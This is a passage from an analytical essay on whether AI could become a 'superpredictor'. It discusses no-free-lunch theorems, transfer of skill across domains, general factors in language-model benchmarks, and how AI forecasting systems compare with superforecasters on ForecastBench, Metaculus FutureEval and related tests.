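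Improvements of 4 to 12 percentage points sound small partly because he measures the average probability given to what actually happens, and even a well-calibrated forecaster sometimes lowers that average by moving away from the truth. Suppose an AI sees a set of questions that the market prices at 50% and correctly splits them into a likelier half and a less likely half. To average 54%, it has to give 64% to one half and 36% to the other, because $0.64^2 + 0.36^2 \approx 0.54$. To average 62%, it has to give them about 74% and 26%. A justified move of 14 to 24 points from the market price would be valuable to anyone who had to act on the forecast.

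Alexander acknowledges that the estimates are rough. He guessed some scores using back-of-the-envelope calculations that relied on AI, and he lumps all geopolitical questions together, though some may be far more predictable than others. The scale is logarithmic, which can distort comparisons between gains. He says the true improvement could be "some totally different amount" if AI turns out to be much better or worse than past technologies.

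A deeper weakness of the method is that none of the three comparisons measures a limit. Each relies on the assumption that the last possible improvement in forecasting will be about as large as an earlier improvement. The chess comparison comes closest, since engines may be near perfect play, but chess involves no chance and players can see the whole position, so the limit on chess play has little to do with the limit on predicting geopolitics.

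The estimates also depend heavily on a single score, Samotsvety's. Alexander sets it at 50, based on a track record the team published itself, and mentions a reviewer who thought 40 more realistic. A score of 40 would cut the team's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5, the second estimate from 65 to 45, and the chess estimate from 85 to about 50 or 55.

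## Does skill at prediction carry over from one domain to another?

A superpredictor has to reach each domain's limit on predictive accuracy. That is easier if learning to forecast wars also makes a system better at forecasting storms. DragonGod's two hypotheses about general intelligence differ on whether skill carries over in this way, and DragonGod's conclusion about superprediction depends on whether it does.

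### What "compact" means

In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, DragonGod uses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of general intelligence as efficient optimization across domains, and calls an algorithm compact if it isn't made up of many narrower ones. Under the compact hypothesis, one such algorithm is enough for the real world. DragonGod also offers weaker versions, for example that the algorithm works in most important domains, or that it works better in more important ones. Under the ensemble hypothesis, general intelligence needs many narrow algorithms, because compact ones are either very inefficient or not universal.

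A predictor can have a short definition without being compact in DragonGod's sense. AIXI, the ideal agent that plans with a prior like Solomonoff's, can be defined in a line or two, yet DragonGod counts AIXI and its approximations as composite. This is presumably because AIXI predicts by running every program and weighting the results. One of those programs might forecast tides and another bond yields, so a brief instruction to run them all still produces an ensemble of specialists.

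The compact and ensemble hypotheses differ most clearly on what happens when a predictor improves in one domain. If the compact hypothesis is true, the improvement reliably carries over to other domains, including new ones, and DragonGod concludes that superprediction would be feasible. If the ensemble hypothesis is true, a predictor can improve in a domain only by learning that domain, which need not help it elsewhere. An AI would then have to learn every domain separately to excel in all of them, which DragonGod calls infeasible and also argues would not be worthwhile. The two hypotheses are the ends of a spectrum, and DragonGod tentatively places reality nearer the ensemble end.

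### Could an AI just learn every domain?

One reader objected that an AI could learn all the domains, especially as it could run many copies in parallel. If learning a domain cost \$1 million, learning ten thousand of them would cost \$10 billion. Copies can also share what they learn, whereas a pianist can't hand her years of practice to a colleague. The definition of superprediction allows a thousand specialists behind one interface, so having to learn each domain separately makes superprediction expensive but not impossible.

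Parallel copies save time but don't create data. The record of presidential elections is short, and a new disease has almost no record at all in its first week. If nothing learned in other domains bears on the new disease, a system that can't borrow from them is at no disadvantage, and a very uncertain forecast is already the best one available. If something learned elsewhere does bear on it, the domains weren't really separate. That leaves DragonGod's argument with only the resources required and the limits on memory that made the bus routes compete with the shops.

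Another reader thought DragonGod had left out minds that build special-purpose skills on demand. Such a mind differs from one that applies a single process to every task without adapting, and from one that has a fixed stock of special-purpose skills. Anything that improves how it builds skills, or the hardware they all run on, should help in many domains at once. The reader added that even a single-process mind has to learn particular facts, and that knowing which chess positions are strong doesn't help in Go.

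DragonGod answered that the ensemble hypothesis had always been about the adaptable mind, since there are too many possible problems for any fixed set of skills to cover. But DragonGod denied that such a mind could carry its gains over to other domains as the compact hypothesis requires. Getting better at building skills mostly means learning the next domain faster, and it doesn't make forecasts more accurate in all the domains already learned.

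The difference between learning speed and accuracy is smaller than this suggests. Suppose a learner's avoidable log loss after $n$ examples is $10/n$ bits per forecast, and an improved learner's is $5/n$. The improved learner needs half as many examples to reach any given accuracy, so it learns twice as fast. But in a domain with only 1,000 examples, it is also more accurate, with an avoidable loss of 0.005 bits instead of 0.010. An AI that had kept its records could relearn every old domain with the better method and halve its avoidable loss in all of them.

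DragonGod's distinction holds where examples are plentiful. After ten million examples, the two learners differ by less than a millionth of a bit. It also holds if relearning takes too many resources. But the domains where forecasters have the most to gain, such as wars and elections, tend to have few examples.

### No free lunch

DragonGod's theoretical reason for doubting the compact hypothesis is the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Loosely, all algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. David Wolpert published the version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a version for search and optimization in 1997.

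*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with an example. Every morning someone gets a bowl of oatmeal and predicts whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the outcomes of previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table compares a rule that predicts the same outcome as yesterday with a rule that predicts the opposite. Both predict T on the first day.

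| History | Errors of "same as yesterday" | Errors of "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each of the 128 possible rules makes 12 errors in 24 predictions. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories and three errors in one history. This happens because, whatever has occurred so far, exactly half of the histories that fit it continue one way and half continue the other.

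The result depends on counting all eight histories equally, which is the same as assuming that a fair coin decides each breakfast. Knowing yesterday's breakfast then doesn't help you predict today's. If each breakfast instead matches the one before it 80% of the time, and the first is equally likely to be good or bad, "same as yesterday" makes 0.9 errors on average and "opposite of yesterday" makes 2.1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that if all histories are equally likely, a green sky tomorrow is as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

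Wolpert argued that anyone who thinks the real world favors their algorithm has to justify that belief, and that as many distributions over problems favor one algorithm as favor another. He did not claim that algorithms perform equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting the distributions equally repeats the assumption that all problems are equally likely, but applies it to distributions instead. Wolpert has not justified his own assumption, so they see no reason why the burden of proof should fall only on his critics.

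The theorem is even less of a problem for superprediction because it concerns the number of errors in definite predictions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it need not hold for other measures of error, and it fails for the Brier score. If a fair coin decides each breakfast, a forecaster who always says 50% has a better expected Brier score than any forecaster who doesn't. That forecaster would be a superpredictor in a world where learning is impossible, although the forecasts would be useless.

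Under a weaker version of the theorem, which doesn't use the average, every rule that turns data into predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. For example, "same as yesterday" is wrong every time in the history NTN, while a rule that happened to predict N, T and N would be right every time. Like Putnam's proof, this shows that every such rule relies on assumptions that don't suit every situation.

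Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this lesson is correct but harmless for many standard methods, because those methods take assumptions as an input alongside the data. A statistician chooses a model for the problem, and the method then does about as well as that model allows. This is a good defense of statistics, but a single AI that covers every domain has to choose its own models, so the whole system is again a rule that turns data into predictions. Its assumptions would have to suit every domain in the real world.

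### How much structure do real problems share?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that one broad assumption, a preference for simplicity, suits most real problems. Their evidence is that real data are compressible. A model that predicts labels can be used to store them in about as many bits as its total log loss plus the length of the model itself. For random labels, this almost never saves space. But using neural networks, Goldblum and colleagues compressed labels to well below the size that random ones would need, both for two standard photograph collections and for most of the data tables they tried. Real problems are therefore not a uniform sample of all possible problems.

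A smaller experiment shows how a preference for simplicity can improve prediction. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) looks at functions of seven yes/no inputs. There are 128 combinations of inputs and so $2^{128}$ possible functions. No learner beats chance on combinations it hasn't seen when its results are averaged over all these functions. But a neural network beats chance on the simpler functions, as does a basic learner that considers only functions with short descriptions.

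Lattimore and Hutter proved that if problems come up with the probabilities that Solomonoff's prior gives them, some algorithm beats guessing. They call the result "extremely weak", because the learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of cases and is guaranteed to do only slightly better than chance on the rest.

They get a more useful guarantee for an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with the labels it has seen. If the true rule has a complexity of $K$ bits, there are $n$ cases, and the learner sees a small random share $\theta$ of the labels, its error rate on the remaining cases is at most roughly

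$$\frac{2K}{n\theta}.$$

For a rule of 500 bits, a million cases and a tenth of the labels, this comes to 1%, not counting some constants that might double it. But no program can run this algorithm, because finding the simplest rule is uncomputable.

The sample also has to be broad. In one of their examples, the cases are the 16 strings of four binary digits, and each string's label is its first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will conclude that the label is always 0 and be wrong about the other eight. A random sample of eight would almost certainly include both labels. A preference for simplicity can't replace missing evidence, so an AI still needs evidence from each domain it predicts.

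These results support a modest version of the compact hypothesis, in which a single method of *learning* works in many domains. They don't show that what a system learns in one domain is useful in another. The reader who described the adaptable mind also doubted that a world with more structure must favor a single method. A flat plain with a hundred tall, thin spikes offers a lot to anyone who can find them, but they have to find each one separately. There is less to gain on a broad hill covered in random bumps, yet one simple method finds its top.

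A system that relies on many narrow methods also has to work out which one to use. Goldblum and colleagues show that this costs little. Suppose a system tries 1,000 methods on 10,000 cases that it kept out of training, and picks the one with the fewest errors. A standard bound gives 95% confidence that the winner's true error rate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1{,}000/0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.022$$

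above its rate on those cases. Trying a thousand methods takes computing power, but it hardly increases the risk of choosing a bad one. This weakens the case that an ensemble is infeasible. It also blurs DragonGod's distinction, because a menu of methods together with a rule for choosing among them is itself an algorithm that works in many domains.

### Brains and chess lessons

DragonGod finds the human brain the most persuasive evidence for the ensemble hypothesis. Damage to one region of an adult's visual cortex can leave the person able to recognize objects but unable to tell faces apart. In a much rarer condition, people recognize faces but not objects. Face recognition is itself specialized. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. In studies of white infants, three-month-olds recognized familiar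 faces from all four ethnic groups tested, while nine-month-olds recognized only those from their own group. DragonGod wouldn't expect this narrowing if one general algorithm handled all perception.

But DragonGod also mentions that in people born blind, the visual cortex handles other tasks, such as reading braille. If the same tissue can support either sight or reading by touch, a general learning process may build the specialized circuits. The narrowing in babies also fits this, since a learner with limited capacity should concentrate on the kinds of faces it meets. The evidence counts against a mind that uses one unchanging process for everything, but it can't show how much of the specialization comes from learning and how much from evolution. DragonGod concedes that evolution might not have produced a compact design even if one was possible, because it can only modify what already exists.

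Studies of training give more direct evidence about transfer. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, to similar tasks, from far transfer, to very different ones. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of experiments in which children learned chess or music, or trained their working memory, and then took tests of other cognitive and academic skills. The average gains were small to moderate, but smaller in better-designed experiments, such as those where the comparison group also took up a new activity. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs. This supports DragonGod's claim that improving in one domain usually doesn't help in others, at least for people.

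People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even if practicing one does little to improve their scores on the rest. *The General Factor Of Correctness*, a 2015 post on Scott Alexander's earlier blog Slate Star Codex, asks whether people who are right about one disputed question are also more likely to be right about others. If so, economists who correctly backed an unpopular theory about the first settlers of the Americas should be a little more trustworthy on economics.

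The best evidence in the post comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which a few thousand volunteers forecast international events. The same small group kept beating everyone else by more than luck would explain, and most of that group were not specialists in international relations. One, a pharmacist, said she didn't know much about the subject. Their skill therefore carried over from one country or crisis to the next. But all the questions were about international affairs, so the post suggests testing the same people on sports results, industry trends and the findings of space probes.

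Even a positive result would be hard to interpret. People might score well in many fields because they are intelligent, because they defer to experts, or merely because they aren't cranks. They might also be well calibrated. That habit can carry over to any subject, but it requires no knowledge of the subject, as the clerk in the rainy town showed.

Calibration is also distinct from intelligence. According to the post, the correlation between calibration and IQ was only 0.14 in survey data from LessWrong readers, so variation in IQ accounts for about 2% of the variation in calibration.

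### Networks outside their own domain

Machines allow cleaner tests than people do, because researchers have far more control over what a neural network learns. Goldblum and colleagues took networks designed for images and gave them tables of data about advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged to look like pictures. Neighboring pixels were unrelated, which removed the regularity that the design exploits. The networks still predicted unseen cases better than chance, by mathematically guaranteed margins. But Goldblum and colleagues trained a new network on each table, so only the design carried over. The result again supports a general method of learning and doesn't show whether knowledge transfers.

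In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mostly on text, to compress images and sound without retraining it. The better a model predicts the data, the smaller it can make the file. Chinchilla reduced pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a common image format. It reduced recordings of speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a common audio format.

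This is real transfer from text to images and sound, and we would expect it if the compact hypothesis were true. But beating PNG and FLAC doesn't mean predicting images or sound as accurately as possible, because both formats are decades old and fast enough for any computer. And the compressed sizes leave out the network itself, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Chinchilla also receives the earlier part of each piece before it predicts the rest, so it may be working out a suitable method as it goes, as an adaptable mind would.

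*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, describes an attempt to train networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. The training data came from randomly generated programs and so contained a very wide range of patterns. Some of what the networks learned carried over to other kinds of sequences. A single network that predicts the output of many programs may be a step toward a compact universal predictor, or it may have learned a large number of separate tricks, and we can't tell which from its predictions alone.

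General models for time series, which learn from many different records and then forecast new ones, have had less success on unfamiliar patterns. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on predicting the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a simple underlying rule, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, but TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. On random sequences, where no predictor can be expected to beat guessing, all three did about as well as chance.

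These results are weak evidence against the idea that training on many real records automatically produces a general pattern-finder. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers designed them for quantities such as sales and electricity use, where a nearly right forecast is useful. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also used their own measure of complexity both to pick the structured sequences and as the gold standard for predicting them. A fairer test of transfer would compare how well two models forecast sales when they are identical except that only one was trained on electricity data.

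### One factor behind many test scores

Researchers have tested hundreds of language models on the same benchmarks, which are standard tests in subjects such as mathematics and programming. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest, a single ability might explain all the scores. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence. Benchmarks mostly test knowledge and problem-solving, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting.

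The usual measure is the share of the variation in scores that a single factor can account for. If there are $k$ benchmarks and each pair has the same correlation $r$, that share is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 60%. With a correlation of 0.875, it is 90%.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single general factor explained 90% of the variance in 19 language models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with 40–60% typically in human test batteries. Studies of more models found lower shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% for 591 models.

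*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds one general factor, but some pairs of benchmarks remain related after allowing for it. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics rise together more than the factor explains, probably because the knowledge test includes science and mathematics questions. Scores for common sense and for avoiding popular falsehoods tend to move in opposite directions.

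The dominant factor is weaker support for the compact hypothesis than it first appears, because two things can rise together without one causing the other. Among children between the ages of two and twelve, for example, those with bigger feet also know more words, because both increase with age. Similarly, Krakauer notes that early language models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, that most of them learn from overlapping collections of text, and that companies deliberately train for well-known benchmarks. All of this would produce a common factor even if no skill carried over from one subject to another.

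Model size may account for most of the carryover in skill between domains. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed scores from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. When Kearns included size explicitly, that factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted the data better. The statistical model also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than a rival method did.

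If the factor measures size, developers can still improve a system in many domains at once by making it larger. That would help anyone trying to build a superpredictor, but it isn't evidence for either hypothesis over the other, because a larger network might run a single general algorithm better or have room for more narrow ones.

Comparing models of similar age removes some of the confusion. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks and found that the general factor's share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It fell to 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when companies had begun training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialized but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this.

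Four models are too few to show anything. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the largest factor would typically account for around 60% of the variation, because so few points always line up fairly well in some direction. With eight models, it would account for a little under half, so the earlier figure of 92% reflects a real pattern.

All these benchmark studies compare finished models that differ in many ways at once. An experiment could isolate transfer by training two copies of the same model for the same length of time, one on questions about elections and the other on text unrelated to forecasting. If the first copy then forecast rainfall and bond yields more accurately than the second, and better calibration didn't explain the whole gain, skill at prediction would have carried over.

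## How accurate are AI forecasters now, and across how many domains?

A single language model can already forecast elections, oil prices and disease outbreaks. With the right software around it, it is about as accurate as top human forecasters, at least on questions resolved within a few months. There is much less evidence of its accuracy on conditional questions, events years away and the progress of AI itself. Specialized programs still do the forecasting in domains such as the weather.

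### How an AI forecaster works

A language model by itself has no information about events after its training, so developers run it inside a *scaffold*, a program that gathers current information, passes it to the model and processes the answers. The forecasting site Metaculus enters dozens of simple bots built this way in its tournaments. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, most of these bots search the internet, put a summary of the news into a prompt of about 30 lines, run the prompt through a language model five times, and submit a combination of the five forecasts. The prompt includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about.

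Stronger systems do more research. One made by Cassi AI first writes sub-questions and search queries. If the question is whether a country will hold an election by June, the sub-questions might be whether parliament has set a date and whether the government has the votes to postpone it. The system then retrieves recent documents, discards the irrelevant and outdated ones, and gets forecasts from several language models. Another model analyzes their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

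AI forecasters' main advantage over humans is how much research they can do. A forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen writes in Telling the Future that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

Combining several forecasts helps because the same system gives different answers each time. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* describes an experiment that ran an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus eight times on each of 200 questions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* reports an average standard deviation of 0.08 among the eight probabilities, and on 38% of the questions some runs were above 50% and others below. For forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_n$ with average $\bar p$, and an outcome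 $o$ of 0 or 1,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 = (\bar p - o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the average Brier score of the separate runs, and the first term on the right is the Brier score of their average forecast. The difference is the variance of the runs, which here is about $0.08^2 = 0.0064$. Averaging lowers the Brier score by that amount whatever the outcome, but it can't remove an error that all the runs share. That is a reason to combine models from different companies, which may make different mistakes.

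It is unclear which other features matter. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, a survey of people who entered bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, found no statistically significant link between a bot's score and researching sub-questions, scraping websites or calling the model more often. Letting the model reason for longer seems to help, since it improved the score in all eight pairs of otherwise similar bots that Metaculus compared. Scaffolds have become more useful. Metaculus's best simple bot came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

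### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a regularly updated test of the same name, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The test uses two kinds of questions. A program generates *dataset questions* from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events.

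In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, including entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system led the group and was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

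Forecasters that are "statistically indistinguishable" may still differ in accuracy. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figure was 14–16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead that the test has too few questions to detect.

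The most recent superforecaster predictions also date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how superforecasters would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments had shown that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but this is a fair objection to treating the 2024 scores as the best that humans can do.

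Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are merely copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Copying a good market produces a good score, but it doesn't help on questions that no market covers. AI systems had matched superforecasters on the dataset questions by May, which is some evidence that they aren't just copying. However, those questions favor machines, because they mostly involve looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before.

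Early results can also mislead. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that three of them had fallen below the superforecasters by April. At that time, the best AI had a Brier score of about 0.059 on market questions, compared with 0.039 for superforecasters.

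### FutureEval

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts by giving people and bots the same new questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), chosen for their records on the site, answer 99 questions. They had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of a team of ten bots, chosen for their results on the tournament's other questions.

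For a yes/no question with the answer "yes", the bot team's score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}.$$

The score is a difference in log loss, so 0 means equal accuracy and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table shows what each average score would mean on a single question if the Pros gave the actual outcome a probability of 50%.

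| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 | 49.9% |

The bots hardly gained on the Pros until the middle of 2025, and then almost caught up within a year. The Pros were still slightly ahead in both 2026 seasons, but chance could easily explain leads this small. Given the spread of the spring scores, confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 800 questions.

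Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did so in summer. The spring ranking is a little unfair to the bots because it uses total points, so good forecasters score lower if they leave questions unanswered. One bot that answered only 71 questions had a higher average score than six of the ten Pros.

One possible reason the teams finished so close, even though the individual Pros were ahead, is that the Pros had already read each other's forecasts, so combining them added little. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts may have helped more. In spring, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while the ten-bot team scored −1.25. However, adding weak bots makes a team worse, and a team of all 274 bots in summer scored −12.08.

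### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone, with hundreds of entrants. AIs finished first, second and fifth in the contest that ended in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. The Hindustan Times reported that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than \$15 million between them.

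A contest with hundreds of entrants is a poor way to measure small differences in skill, because the winner is usually lucky as well as skilled. The human entrants also weren't necessarily the best in the world. *Telling the Future* compares such results to exhibition matches. These results show that a cheap system can compete with strong amateurs, but FutureEval is better evidence about top forecasters.

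### Many topics, one kind of question

FutureEval covers 17 categories, including law, space, health and cryptocurrencies. But the 99 questions average only about six per category, too few to tell whether the bots match the Pros in each one. If the bots beat the Pros on economic statistics, their overall score could hide weaker forecasts in geopolitics, and a bot that trailed the Pros in any category would not be a superpredictor. Most of the questions also suit language models, because they concern events in the near future that news reports or official statistics will settle.

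Chatbots have done less well at fantasy football, a popular game in which players pick a team of real footballers and score points based on how they perform. *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) describes a Reuters analysis in which teams run on chatbots' instructions averaged 499 points over the first eight weeks of the English season. The average human had 502, and the top 1,000 humans had about 75 more than the chatbots. If those were the top 1,000 in the current table, they were probably lucky as well as skilled, so the gap in skill is smaller than the gap in points. A program built specifically for the game finished in the top 0.5% the season before.

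In some scientific domains, specialized models still make the predictions. GraphCast and similar models forecast the weather, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system trained on structures biologists had already measured, predicts the shapes of proteins. Forecasting bots, which read documents and reason about them in words, do neither. A language model could run a weather program and report the result, which the definition of superprediction would allow, but the accuracy would come from the weather program.

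### Conditional and causal questions

People choosing a policy want to know what would happen under each option, but such forecasts are harder to test than ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the task. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved but are still behind top superforecasters.

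Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy will be weak before an election. If it is weak, the opposition has an 80% chance of winning, and there is a 60% chance of a recession the following year. If it is strong, those chances are 40% and 10%. Suppose also that the winner has no effect on the economy. The correct conditional forecasts are still far apart:

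$$\Pr(\text{recession} \mid \text{opposition wins}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 39\%,$$

compared with 19% if the opposition loses. A voter who read these as effects would blame the opposition for a recession it didn't cause. An opposition victory is merely a sign that the economy was already weak.

The solution is to make separate forecasts for a weak and a strong economy. In each case, the chance of recession is the same whoever wins. Ten yes/no background conditions give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. This method only works if the list of conditions includes every important common cause and leaves out the election's own consequences, because holding those consequences fixed would hide part of the election's effect.

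FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, restricts the problem instead. Its *Introducing Decision Forecasts* covers only cases where one person decides, the forecaster knows the full context, and the decision comes soon and is hard to reverse. These conditions presumably help because the forecaster then already knows most of what the choice would reveal. They exclude elections and most other decisions that involve many people.

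### Replaying a world

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, a free strategy game based on *Civilization* in which rival societies build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Computers play all the games. The benchmark stops each game at turn 60 and gives the forecaster a written report with tables, histories and maps, from which it predicts later turns. The forecaster can't find the answers online because the events happen only inside the game. Researchers can also check causal forecasts by rerunning a game under different conditions, which they can't do with a real election.

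Each yes/no question is paired with a numeric one. For example, one question might be whether the Romans will have more money on turn 180 than on turn 60, and the other how much they will have. The researchers score the yes/no questions with the Brier score and the numeric questions with the *continuous ranked probability score*, which adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the amount be below $x$?".

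The researchers can also reload a saved game many times to estimate an outcome's true probability $q$, which a record of real events never contains. If the Romans grow richer in 700 of 1,000 replays, $q$ is about 0.7, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Comparing a model's forecast with $q$ shows how much of its expected loss is avoidable. To answer a causal question, the researchers can change one thing in the saved game, such as whether two societies are at war, and compare the replays with and without the change.

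However, the replays give the chance of each outcome from the complete state of the game, while the forecaster sees only a report. Many different games could produce the same report. If the Romans' neighbor is secretly preparing an invasion, that affects the replays, but no reader of the report could know about it. Finding the best possible forecast from the report alone would require replaying many different games that fit it.

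*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues that more capable language models make worse forecasts when it matters most. In the game Freeciv, long trends sometimes end suddenly in war or conquest, and a model that is too sure of a trend is then badly wrong. It is uncertain how much of this applies outside the game. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a later test that also uses Freeciv, warns that success on the test doesn't validate policy recommendations for human societies.

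### Do the answers fit together?

Asking logically related questions can also reveal errors before outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Daniel Paleka and colleagues measure how much a trader could earn by betting against a system's contradictory forecasts. If a system gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, with each bet paying \$1 if its candidate wins. The trader receives \$1.20 and pays out at most \$1. Paleka and colleagues found that systems with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores.

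Some of this loss is certain before anyone votes. Suppose exactly one of the two candidates must win, and the forecasts add up to $1 + \delta$. Subtracting $\delta/2$ from each forecast lowers the average Brier score by $\delta^2/4$, whoever wins. With $\delta = 0.2$, the system's avoidable loss averages at least 0.01 per question. A superpredictor would have to pass every such consistency check, but passing doesn't guarantee accuracy, since always giving each candidate 50% is also consistent.

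*Telling the Future* says current systems have learned that probabilities add up to 100%, though they still sometimes apply probability incorrectly. The eight runs of the Claude Opus agent often gave different answers to the same question, which is a more basic inconsistency.

### Years ahead

Contests between AI and human forecasters cover only a few months. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers don't want to wait decades for results, and the best long-range evidence it mentions is a study of 25-year forecasts made by people. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

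Developers can test a system on past events by giving it only documents written before those events. This works for events after the model's training, but not for a 20-year forecast made in 2005, because any current model was trained on text about what followed. A fair test would need a model trained on no text written after 2005.

### Forecasting AI itself

According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasting methods usually succeed, but top human forecasters and AI systems underestimate AI progress every year. The post's most striking example is from the summer of 2026, when these forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical problems that each carry a \$1 million prize.

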